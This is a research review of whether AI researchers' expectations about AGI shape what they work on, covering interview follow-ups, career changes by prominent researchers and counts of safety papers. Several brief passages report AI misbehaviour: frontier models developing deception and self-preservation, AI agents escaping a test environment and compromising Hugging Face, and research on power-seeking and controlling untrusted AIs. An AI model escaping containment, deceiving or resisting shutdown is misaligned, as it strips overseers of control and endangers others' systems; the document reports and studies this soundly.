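On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work. So at least 30 people reported a lasting effect on their beliefs but no new actions at work.

Gates concluded that neither timelines nor sympathy for the risk arguments predicted who would report a lasting effect or a new action. People with timelines over 200 years were less likely to act, but so were the 16 who gave a very wide range, of whom one acted. Some people who had said AGI would never happen also acted.

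People who accepted one of the two risk arguments Gates had asked about acted more often than the rest, while people who accepted the other acted less often. The first argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Of the 47 people who accepted it, nine acted, compared with three of the other 35. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Of the 46 who accepted it, five acted, compared with seven of the other 36.

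None of the 12 people who acted had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Seven had said they were not, and five had given no answer. Those seven were 25% of the 28 people who said no and later replied to the email. At the same rate, about three of the 11 interested people who replied would have acted, but none did. This odd result could be luck, because if interest made no difference, all seven would still have come from the 28 who said no about 8% of the time.

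It could also be due to how the answers were sorted. Some interviewees said yes because they worked on near-term safety, such as making today's systems more robust, but the analysis counted their answers as no. They could have found an action to take more easily than most, since their work was already close to the subject.

### What the correlations show

Gates and Shermohammed used rank correlations to look for links between answers. A rank correlation measures how closely two sets of answers agree in how they rank people. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if one order doesn't help predict the other. Many of the answers are yes or no, so most people tie, and the correlation mainly compares how often two groups said yes.

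| Pair of answers | Rank correlation | People | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI to happen; accepts the argument about designers' intentions | 0.28 | 92 | 0.006 |
| Expects AGI to happen; accepts the argument about shutdown | 0.27 | 89 | 0.01 |
| Changed their mind during the interview; reports a lasting effect on beliefs | 0.49 | 50 | 0.0004 |
| Accepts the argument about designers' intentions; reports a new action | 0.19 | 80 | 0.10 |
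| Had heard of AI alignment; reports a new action | −0.24 | 81 | 0.03 |
| Interested in alignment research or already doing it; reports a new action | −0.31 | 41 | 0.049 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if the two answers were unrelated. Gates notes that these values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, which matters because the analysis tested all 36 pairs of the nine main answers. About two of the 36 should fall below 0.05 by luck alone. Six did, and the two weakest were the ones about new actions. Only two of the six would remain significant after a strict correction: people who changed their minds during the interview tended to report a lasting effect, and people who had heard of alignment had also heard of AI safety, which is true almost by definition.

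The correlations are based on whether researchers thought AGI would happen, not on when they expected it. The correlation between this cruder measure and interest in alignment research was not significant even at the 0.1 level. Gates's finding about shorter timelines therefore depends on comparing small groups by eye.

Researchers who believed in AGI also tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.27 among 71 people), as did those who accepted both risk arguments (0.37 among 67). Researchers at prestigious universities may also have more freedom to choose projects, so a larger study would have to account for university rank.

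### Why interested people might not act

Gates came to think that interviewees took the question about working on alignment as a more practical one. They seemed to consider whether they were free to take on a project that related to their current research and fit their own idea of alignment, which some took to mean ethics. Almost everyone who was interested said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who said no mentioned other priorities and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Some thought they were too far from the leading edge of AI to be useful.

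These answers suggest that a researcher could expect AGI fairly soon, accept the arguments for worrying about it, and still have no project to move to. The comparison by sector weakly supports this. Industry researchers tended slightly towards shorter timelines, but academics were somewhat more interested in working on alignment, possibly because they have more say over their topics.

Academics also face pressures that discourage them from acting on their concerns. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, nine of them mainly in AI, about the unintended consequences of their inventions. The researchers generally thought it important to consider such consequences but rarely did. They had no formal process for it, and academia rewarded fast progress and publications. The interviewers didn't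 ask about AGI, but a researcher who wanted to change topic because of it would face the same pressures.

### How much the follow-up can show

The strongest part of the study is its 95% follow-up rate, which means that people who didn't reply could have biased the results only a little. But only 12 of 82 people did something new, and the true share among similar researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%. If all 19 people with timelines under 50 years had replied and acted at the average rate, about three would have done something new. If short timelines doubled the rate, about six would have, and a difference of three people is hard to distinguish from chance.

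The follow-up also left out some of the people whose expectations were most likely to affect their work. Gates did not email 11 interviewees because they had already agreed to let their transcripts be published. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, five of the 11 were people Gates considered particularly useful to talk to about safety, and they were generally more senior.

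Gates asked what the interview had caused people to do, not whether their expectations affected their work. Someone who had moved to alignment years earlier because they expected AGI would truthfully report no new action. Of the three people already working on alignment, two reported no new action and the third didn't answer. Almost everyone who acted had never heard of alignment before the interview, so the question may mostly have identified people who were new to the subject. The finding that timelines didn't predict action is therefore weak evidence against a link between expectations and research choice.

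The researchers also reported their own actions, and Gates acknowledges that it is hard to know what those actions were. A "yes" could mean anything from mentioning the conversation to a colleague to starting a new project. Some people who answered "no" added comments about projects or decisions, which suggests that they, at least, thought the question was about substantial actions.

Gates wanted more researchers to work on alignment, and wrote up the results largely as advice on how to recruit them. Interviewees knew from the conversation what Gates was worried about, were paid to take part, and received further reading afterwards. Some may have answered yes out of politeness. The study had no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed, so the only evidence that the interviews caused the 12 actions is what the people who took them reported. One person sorted most of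 the answers, and Gates corrected some of the sorting but didn't check all of it.

The recruitment was fairly neutral. Gates has said that the invitation described a study of how researchers perceive AI and did not mention AI safety, though a very low response rate skewed the sample towards certain kinds of people, including friendly ones.

Both rounds also took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. Researchers would probably learn less from a similar interview today, so it could well lead to fewer new actions. But interested researchers now have more alignment jobs and projects to move into.

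### Later calls and interviews

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that introduced experienced machine-learning professionals to AI safety in one-on-one calls. Arkose reports calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, when it closed for lack of funding. It says that 52% of them gave feedback, and that 78% of those felt the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If nobody else felt that way, the figure for all 311 would be 41%.

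Most of the reported changes were small. Arkose reported that, of the first 86 people to answer, 62% expected the call to speed them up by at most three months and 14% by three to 12 months. Another three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of trajectory. All of them answered straight after the call, so the figures show what people thought they would do.

Arkose also sent a short form six months later, and says that professionals had taken "a variety of concrete actions". When a reader asked whether it tracked career changes and publications, Arkose shared a graph of responses to the form and said it couldn't share specific cases because of privacy concerns. Arkose doesn't report whether people who expected AGI sooner were more likely to act. The participants were unusual, since only 2.3% of the people Arkose approached by email responded, and many of the other participants came through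 programmes for people already interested in AI safety.

Later interviews with AI researchers have mostly been about forecasts. Field and colleagues interviewed each participant only once. The two smaller studies they describe, of eight and five researchers, focused on what would hold back automated AI research and when it might arrive. No later study seems to have recorded researchers' AGI timelines and then checked what they worked on afterwards.

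### How well intentions predict behaviour

Psychologists have studied the gap between intentions and actions far more thoroughly than anyone has studied it in AI researchers. Much of their work uses Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, in which people form an intention from their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them, and how much control they think they have. Expecting AGI soon would mainly affect attitude, by making alignment research seem more valuable. A PhD student might still decide against it because a supervisor disapproves or a grant is tied to another topic.

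Intentions predict behaviour fairly well. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour across 422 studies, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in what people do.

Changing someone's intention has a smaller effect. Webb and Sheeran (*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*) looked at experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. A medium-to-large change in intention changed behaviour by 0.36 standard deviations, which means the average treated person would do more of the behaviour than about 64% of the untreated group.

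The gap between intention and action comes mostly from people who intend to act and don't, whom Sheeran and Webb call "inclined abstainers". In an earlier review of research on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, Sheeran found that a median of 47% of people who intended to act didn't, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did. Gates found the reverse, since none of the 11 interested people acted but a quarter of those who said no did. At the rate in Sheeran's review, about six of the 11 would have acted.

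The most likely explanation is that they were interested but had not yet formed an intention to act. People who say they would first need to learn more and find a suitable problem haven't decided to do anything. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions are more likely to lead to action when they are stable over time, the action is easy, and the goal is specific. None of these conditions is met when the interest arises during an hour's conversation and the work requires new skills and possibly a new grant. Many researchers would also have to take preparatory steps, such as finding collaborators, and people often fail at that stage even when their intentions are strong.

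Researchers' expectations about AGI should predict what they do less well than their intentions do. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict behaviour better than attitudes or perceptions of risk do, and a belief about when AGI will arrive is further removed from a decision than either of those. Suppose expecting AGI soon has a correlation of 0.3 with intending to work on alignment, intending to do so has the usual correlation of 0.53 with doing it, and expectations affect behaviour only through intentions. The correlation between expectations and behaviour would then be about 0.16. A study would need roughly 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak. With 82 people, it would miss the correlation about 70% of the time.

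## Researchers who changed their forecasts, their work or their employer

Some well-known researchers have left dated statements of what they expected and why they changed their work or employer, so we can check whether the expectation came before the change. These statements are mostly about what the researchers chose to work on. Only a few relate to publication, and the main examples come from one researcher who left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publishing and another who refused to sign away his right to criticise the company.

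### Bengio and Hinton in 2023

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose research helped found modern deep learning, changed his forecast before he changed his work. In an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that he used to think human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

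When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed progress on deliberate reasoning, although its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had also spent over two years on a training method that he thought might close the remaining gap, so he concluded that his old estimate was badly wrong. His own research therefore helped change his forecast, which later influenced what he worked on.

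Over the winter and spring of 2023, Yoshua Bengio signed a letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and began to doubt the direction of his own work. In June 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, which he describes in *Introducing LawZero* as the result of a scientific direction he took up in 2023 after recognising how fast private labs were moving towards AGI. Its main project is a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Developers could use it to judge whether an action proposed by another AI system would probably cause harm, and block the action if so.

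Bengio's earlier history suggests that his timeline mattered. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns about losing control of superhuman AI. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually but thought it would matter only in the distant future, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason. He changed course in 2023, when he faced much the same argument but expected superhuman AI much sooner.

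Bengio's career comes about as close as a single career can to isolating the effect of a timeline, but his forecast was not the only thing that changed. He had also come to think that AI built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can. He also writes about his fear for his grandchild. By the time he founded LawZero, there was newer evidence to react to. LawZero (2025) says the organisation was founded because frontier models were developing behaviours such as deception and self-preservation.

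He was also unusually free to act. He could stay a professor, and his new project was still about machine reasoning, so much of what he knew probably remained useful. Most of the interested researchers in Gates's interviews felt less prepared.

His expectations have since changed again, this time after the research rather than before it. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest safety risks. As the head of a nonprofit, he has reason to speak well of its research, but he would presumably say the same if the research were going well.

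Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, reached a similar forecast at about the same time, but he left his job. He had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", he said in an interview quoted by WHDH, a Boston television station. By May 2023 he had resigned from Google and his tentative estimate was 5 to 20 years, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in another interview that week, quoted by Fortune (2023). The new forecast and the resignation became public almost together, so the evidence for which came first is his own account.

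In a post on 1 May, reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, Hinton said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He added that Google had acted very responsibly. He was describing a change in what he felt free to say, and he didn't mention a paper that Google had stopped or a project he wanted to drop. He had already spoken publicly about AI's potential for harm while he worked there. He was also 75 and might have retired soon anyway.

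### LeCun and the choice of method

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, thinks most of the industry is using the wrong method. In an April 2026 lecture, he called it "complete BS" to expect large language models to reach human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

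LeCun's work follows from this. His company, AMI Labs, builds world models, which predict the state of the world after a given action, so that a system can plan by comparing the results of possible actions. The company's approach starts from V-JEPA, a design LeCun created at Meta that learns from video and spatial data. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, but he continued the research he had been doing there. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first one, Llama.

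LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's technology chief had backed his research, but that throughout 2025 the company concentrated on catching up with rivals on language models, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. If he is right, he resigned both because competition changed Meta's research and because his belief about method made him unwilling to change with it.

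LeCun had reasons to leave Meta besides his doubts about language models. Meta had put him under Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old executive whom LeCun called inexperienced in research, and LeCun told the Financial Times that staying had become "politically difficult". A researcher who believed in language models might have left for the same reasons.

LeCun now has a financial interest in his forecast. Smith (2025) reported talks that would value AMI Labs at roughly $3.5 billion before its launch, and by April it had raised more than $1 billion. But the belief is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, because he was already calling language models a dead end when he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them. He said as he left that many people there would have liked him to stop.

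LeCun's belief about how to build AGI predicts what he works on far better than his forecast of when it will arrive. A survey that collected only dates would group him with everyone else who doubts that AGI will arrive within five years, including people who never think about it.

### Leaving OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, has the best-documented forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median estimates, each being the year by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive. Most of these estimates are based on statements he made at the time.

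| Date of estimate | Median year for AGI | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Before OpenAI |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Before OpenAI |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Before OpenAI |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Before OpenAI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | At OpenAI |
| February 2024 | 2027 | At OpenAI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | After OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | After OpenAI |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | After OpenAI |

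The first two figures are rough conversions from the odds he gave for 2040, and the November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Still, his timeline clearly shortened by decades before he took the job, and that may well have been one reason he took it.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 both before and after he resigned, so a change in forecast can't explain why he left. He wrote on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that he quit his employer after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. His opinion of the company had changed, and his short timeline presumably made that opinion more urgent, since someone who expected AGI in 2070 could have waited to see whether the company improved. In 2025 he pushed his median back by more than three years, and he kept forecasting AI for a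 living.

Joining OpenAI may have moved his forecast from 2029 to 2027. But the AI Futures Project gives both early and late 2022 for his arrival there, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it's hard to tell whether the job or ChatGPT's release changed his forecast.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, and expected to lose equity worth millions of dollars as a result. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he had been "very tempted to just take the money", although his family would have been fine without it. OpenAI later dropped the policy and he kept the equity. His willingness to give it up is much better evidence of sincerity than a survey answer.

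In Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount*, Kokotajlo also said that members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, faced a "chilling effect" when they tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He was a former employee describing what had happened to colleagues, and he had already lost confidence in the company.

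Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years, partly because of constraints on publishing. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he says that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He thinks some constraints are reasonable in industry, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had become too much for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done much of what he set out to do. He says these reasons are hard to rank.

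Here a researcher changed employers partly because of a rule about publishing. If others leave labs for the same reason, researchers at nonprofits will tend to care more about publishing than those at labs, and comparing the two groups will exaggerate the effect of their employers' rules.

Brundage gives no date for AGI in the post. He had decided around 12 years earlier to devote his life to something close to OpenAI's mission, so he held a general belief in AGI when he joined the company, while he worked there and when he left. He writes that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI's leaders stayed in their jobs, though he writes that they would not find this claim controversial.

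His view of timelines did affect what he chose to study. He used to tell effective altruists that forecasting wasn't necessarily a good use of their time, because many policies were worth adopting regardless of when AGI would arrive. He changed his mind when he came to think that most policymakers won't act unless they see the situation as urgent, and he put assessing and forecasting AI progress first on his list of research interests. He expected people to take his warnings more seriously once he left the industry, because warnings from people inside it are often dismissed as hype. He also found it easier to "feel" that AGI was near when he worked at a company, and didn't know why, since public systems were not far behind those in the labs. This is weak evidence against the idea that lab staff have shorter timelines mainly because they see better systems.

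Other researchers who left OpenAI gave related reasons. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, said he feared the pace of development and the pressure rivals put on one another to speed up (Nolan, 2025). Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, said he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities before reaching a "breaking point".

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI left within several months. Kokotajlo left because he thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unprepared for it, and he believed the others had similar reasons, though he did not comment on each resignation, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. Slightly more than half stayed, and many of them had probably taken up this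 work because of similar expectations.

### People who are worried and stay

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", which calls for ways to slow automated AI development. They far outnumber the researchers who have publicly resigned over AGI. Signing doesn't show that their work goes against their beliefs, because someone may want all companies to slow down together and still think that slowing one alone would just let another take the lead.

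Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took a similar position in September but did not resign. In a post published by OpenAI and quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He called for "extreme caution" and said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that broader interventions were required.

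One reason to stay is the hope of influencing the company. When Brundage explained his own departure, he advised many or most people to work at OpenAI if they could. He argued that regulation leaves many decisions about frontier AI to the people inside the companies, so each employee's care and opinions matter. He thought this applied even to capabilities researchers, provided they used their influence to make the work safer. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike also ended his farewell by asking those who remained to change the company's culture.

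There is some evidence that insiders have had influence. Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first several system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests. But OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team as he left, and had dissolved its Superalignment team five months earlier. Sources cited by Fortune (2024) said staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch. If people with senior safety jobs could not get more than that, a junior engineer could probably change very little. Adler's point about rivals weakens the argument further, because even if an employee persuaded one company to be careful, its rivals could still pressure it to speed up again.

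OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Worried insiders may have contributed to the pause, but a public security breach would have been a reason to pause even without them.

The other common reason is that somebody else would do the work. Hinton, who regretted part of his life's work, told an interviewer in 2023 that he consoled himself with this "normal excuse" (Fortune, 2023). Calling it an excuse suggests that it did not fully satisfy him. The argument is least convincing for the most sought-after people. Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his startup's team, which would make little sense if others could easily have done the same work. An ordinary engineer at a lab with thousands of applicants can more plausibly claim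 to be replaceable, but therefore has less influence from inside, so it's difficult for one person to argue strongly for both their replaceability and their influence.

Bengio suspects that psychology plays a part, because people want to see their work as good and will dismiss the thought that it could be destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He applies this warning to himself and to others who take strong positions on AI risk. A researcher who has just given up a well-paid job also has a reason to believe that leaving was necessary.

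A researcher who stays in a job for the sake of influence is acting on an expectation about AGI, whether or not the arguments for staying are sound. Their career history would look the same if they were indifferent to AGI.

### The moves of June 2026

Several prominent researchers changed labs in June 2026. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind most current language models, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Barret Zoph left OpenAI for the second time, and Nvidia hired the startup Essential AI's team, including Ashish Vaswani.

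Axios quotes none of the four on their motives and calls Zoph's departure unexplained. It suggests that top researchers weigh money, access to computing power, a company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use that power responsibly. OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer shares before their expected stock-market listings. Axios does not include Google DeepMind's stricter publication rules among these factors, though they might have mattered to some researchers.

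Someone who expected AI to start improving itself soon might choose the lab most likely to achieve this first, or the one they trusted most with the result, but someone with no opinion about AGI might choose the same lab for its computers and shares. Axios links the competition for researchers to a widespread belief that AGI is near, but the link could be entirely due to employers, who may pay more for talent because they themselves expect AGI, whatever the researchers think.

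### Why these cases can't give a rate

Bengio, Hinton and Kokotajlo all came to expect AGI within about 20 years, and all three changed their work or employer. These cases don't show that short timelines usually have this effect, because the three men's forecasts attracted attention largely when they announced the changes. In Gates's follow-up, most of the people who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs had done nothing new at work, and a journalist looking for career stories would probably have missed them.

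Fame also distorts the sample by making it easier to act on a belief. LeCun could raise a billion dollars for an unfashionable method, and Bengio could start a research organisation, but a PhD student with the same opinions might have to finish a thesis on something else. Ordinary researchers therefore probably act on their beliefs less often than the famous cases suggest. The sample also misses some quiet decisions, because people who turn down an offer from a frontier lab because of their views on AGI seldom announce it.

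People's reasons are also hard to establish. Those who signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement weren't free to criticise the company, so their silence about AGI risk is weak evidence of why they left. Even people who record their forecasts can forget why they changed them. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, shortened his median forecast from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024. In early 2026 he wrote that he had forgotten why, but thought it was at least partly because he had spent time around people with shorter timelines.

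Kokotajlo's estimate for OpenAI's safety staff comes closest to a departure rate, because it implies how many people stayed as well as how many left. It would be usable only if someone had asked both groups for their timelines before the departures began, and had also asked colleagues who worked on other things and expected AGI much later.

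## What AI papers are about

The careers of a few famous researchers can't show how often people act on their expectations, but nearly all researchers publish papers that show what they chose to work on. Studies that sort papers by subject cover the work of thousands of people at once. These studies record what researchers work on but not whether or when they expect AGI, so at best they can show whether the field as a whole works on what its members say in surveys that they expect or want.

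### How to measure a field's range of topics

In a topic study, researchers usually collect papers, use a statistical model to sort them by subject, and calculate how widely the papers spread across subjects each year. The model identifies groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. For example, "GPU", "CPU" and "TensorFlow" might form one topic. A paper can belong partly to several topics.

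In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) applied this method to AI papers on a large preprint server up to August 2020. They started with about 89,000 papers filed under four AI categories and added papers from other fields that used the same technical terms unusually often. After they removed topics that were too general or too hard to interpret, about 560 topics remained.

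They measured diversity in three ways. The first, balance, is how evenly papers are spread across topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, and a higher total means less diversity. For example, a field with half its papers on language and half on vision would score 0.5, while one with 90% on language and 10% on vision would score 0.82.

The second measure, the Rao-Stirling index, also accounts for how different the topics are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Topics that rarely appear in the same paper count as far apart. In the invented field, this index would fall by almost two thirds as language grew from 50% to 90%. The third measure comes from research on species diversity. It adds up the distances between topics without weighting them by share, so it wouldn't change as long as somebody still worked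 on vision.

On the first two measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread, and stopped rising around 2017. The third measure mostly levelled off earlier. When Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different topic model and a different definition of an AI paper, they generally found the same plateau, and in some versions a decline. The evidence is therefore stronger for stagnation than for decline. The number of papers was also growing so fast that researchers could have been exploring many more ideas than before even while measured diversity stayed flat.

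Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on all three measures. Company researchers concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and hardware for deep learning, and did less work on health and ethics. The organisations with the narrowest research seemed to include MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, but the estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain.

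*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar difference by looking at references instead of topics. It scored the novelty of conference papers by how unusual their combinations of cited work were. In 2020, the median score for purely academic teams was 2.8 times that for purely industry teams, and academic work was still more novel after controls for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige.

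The topics that companies specialised in don't look much like the result of expecting AGI. They include recommendation and advertising, which are how several of these companies make money. Companies also specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Some researchers consider this a route to AGI, but it also has ordinary commercial uses.

### The turn to language models

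Later studies suggest that papers have become more alike since 2020, though none exactly repeats the analysis by Klinger's team. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers published in the same year in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. In computer science, the average difference between two papers fell at a nearly constant rate from 2015 to 2025, slowing slightly after 2021. They attribute the fall to researchers converging on deep learning and generative AI, and note that the fall began long before ChatGPT.

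This result covers all of computer science. If AI takes up a growing share of the field, two randomly chosen computer science papers will be more alike on average, even if AI research is as varied as ever. That would explain why Bekkerman and colleagues found diversity falling from 2015, while Klinger's team found it rising in AI until about 2017.

Formatting may also account for part of the fall in diversity. In medicine and biology, an apparent fall mostly disappeared once Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard phrases, such as licensing statements. They didn't make this correction for computer science, where papers were also adopting a common layout. But they looked at the most common technical terms in computer science before concluding that topics had converged, so most of the fall there is probably real.

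In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied 80,814 AI papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year listed "language model" as a keyword until 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4% to 19% in three years. Reinforcement learning grew steadily, from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, and stayed at about 6% of the total. Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that researchers are concentrating on fewer dominant themes, although new subtopics keep appearing within them. One example is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

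Researchers moved to language models even though only a minority in the NLP and AAAI surveys thought scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve the field's problems or reach AGI. By 2025, 447 papers at ACL, the main NLP conference, carried the label "large language models", up from five in 2022. World models, LeCun's preferred alternative, appeared as a keyword in only 40 of the 19,800 conference papers from 2025, or 0.2%.

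There would probably be more work on alternatives to language models if researchers chose topics based on their beliefs about the route to AGI. Researchers who doubt that language models will lead to AGI can still have good reasons to study them. The models are useful, many are free to download, and employers want people who understand them. Papers about language models also include those that show their limits, such as an inability to plan.

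The number of language-model papers roughly tripled between 2022 and 2023, and in the same period the combined forecast in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier. Some researchers may have changed topic because they expected AGI sooner, but it seems more likely that ChatGPT and similar systems changed both the forecasts and the topics. Field-wide totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

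### The share of papers on safety

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety papers with a machine-learning model trained to recognise them. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 English-language articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023. Output more than quadrupled over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly, and safety made up only about 2% of it.

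ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) extends the data to 2024. It doesn't give a new share for safety, but its figures allow a rough estimate. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000 between 2019 and 2024. Nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be about 2.8%. This may not be a real increase from the earlier 2%, because the inputs are rounded and ETO changed its underlying data.

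In the survey by Zhang's team, 68% of researchers wanted safety to have more priority, while 2.8% of papers are about safety. The gap of about 65 percentage points doesn't measure hypocrisy, because the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of papers. Zhang's team asked whether safety should have more priority, but not how much more. If everyone in the majority would be content for safety to rise from 3% of papers to 6%, the field is three points short of what they want. They may also want the field to do more safety research without planning to do any themselves.

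The two figures also describe different groups. Zhang's team surveyed people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, whereas ETO's total includes many people who apply AI to medicine and other fields and would not have received the survey. The share of safety research is much higher among generative AI papers from leading institutions. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 such papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them (12.5%) as safety and reliability research.

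The share of papers counted as safety research depends about as much on the definition of safety as on the choice of papers. ETO says there is no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research, and it deliberately uses a very broad definition. Its earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, describes clusters that include gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Someone can work on any of these without a view on AGI. The share for alignment research alone would be lower.

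The range is just as wide when counting people instead of papers. Only 3% of Gates's interviewees worked on alignment, while perhaps 23% of AAAI respondents called ethics and safety relevant to their research. Both figures are well below 68%, so there is probably a gap between what researchers want for the field and what they work on, but its size depends mostly on how safety work is defined.

### What frontier labs publish on safety

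Any count of papers also misses safety research that companies don't publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024) found 80 papers on the safe development of AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the topic that fitted it best.

| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers |
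|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, including where people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out how a model reasons from its internal parameters | 19 |
| Robustness | Prevent failures on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and inhibit attempts to gain power | 3 |
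| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe by construction | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of deceptive or otherwise concerning AI to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 |

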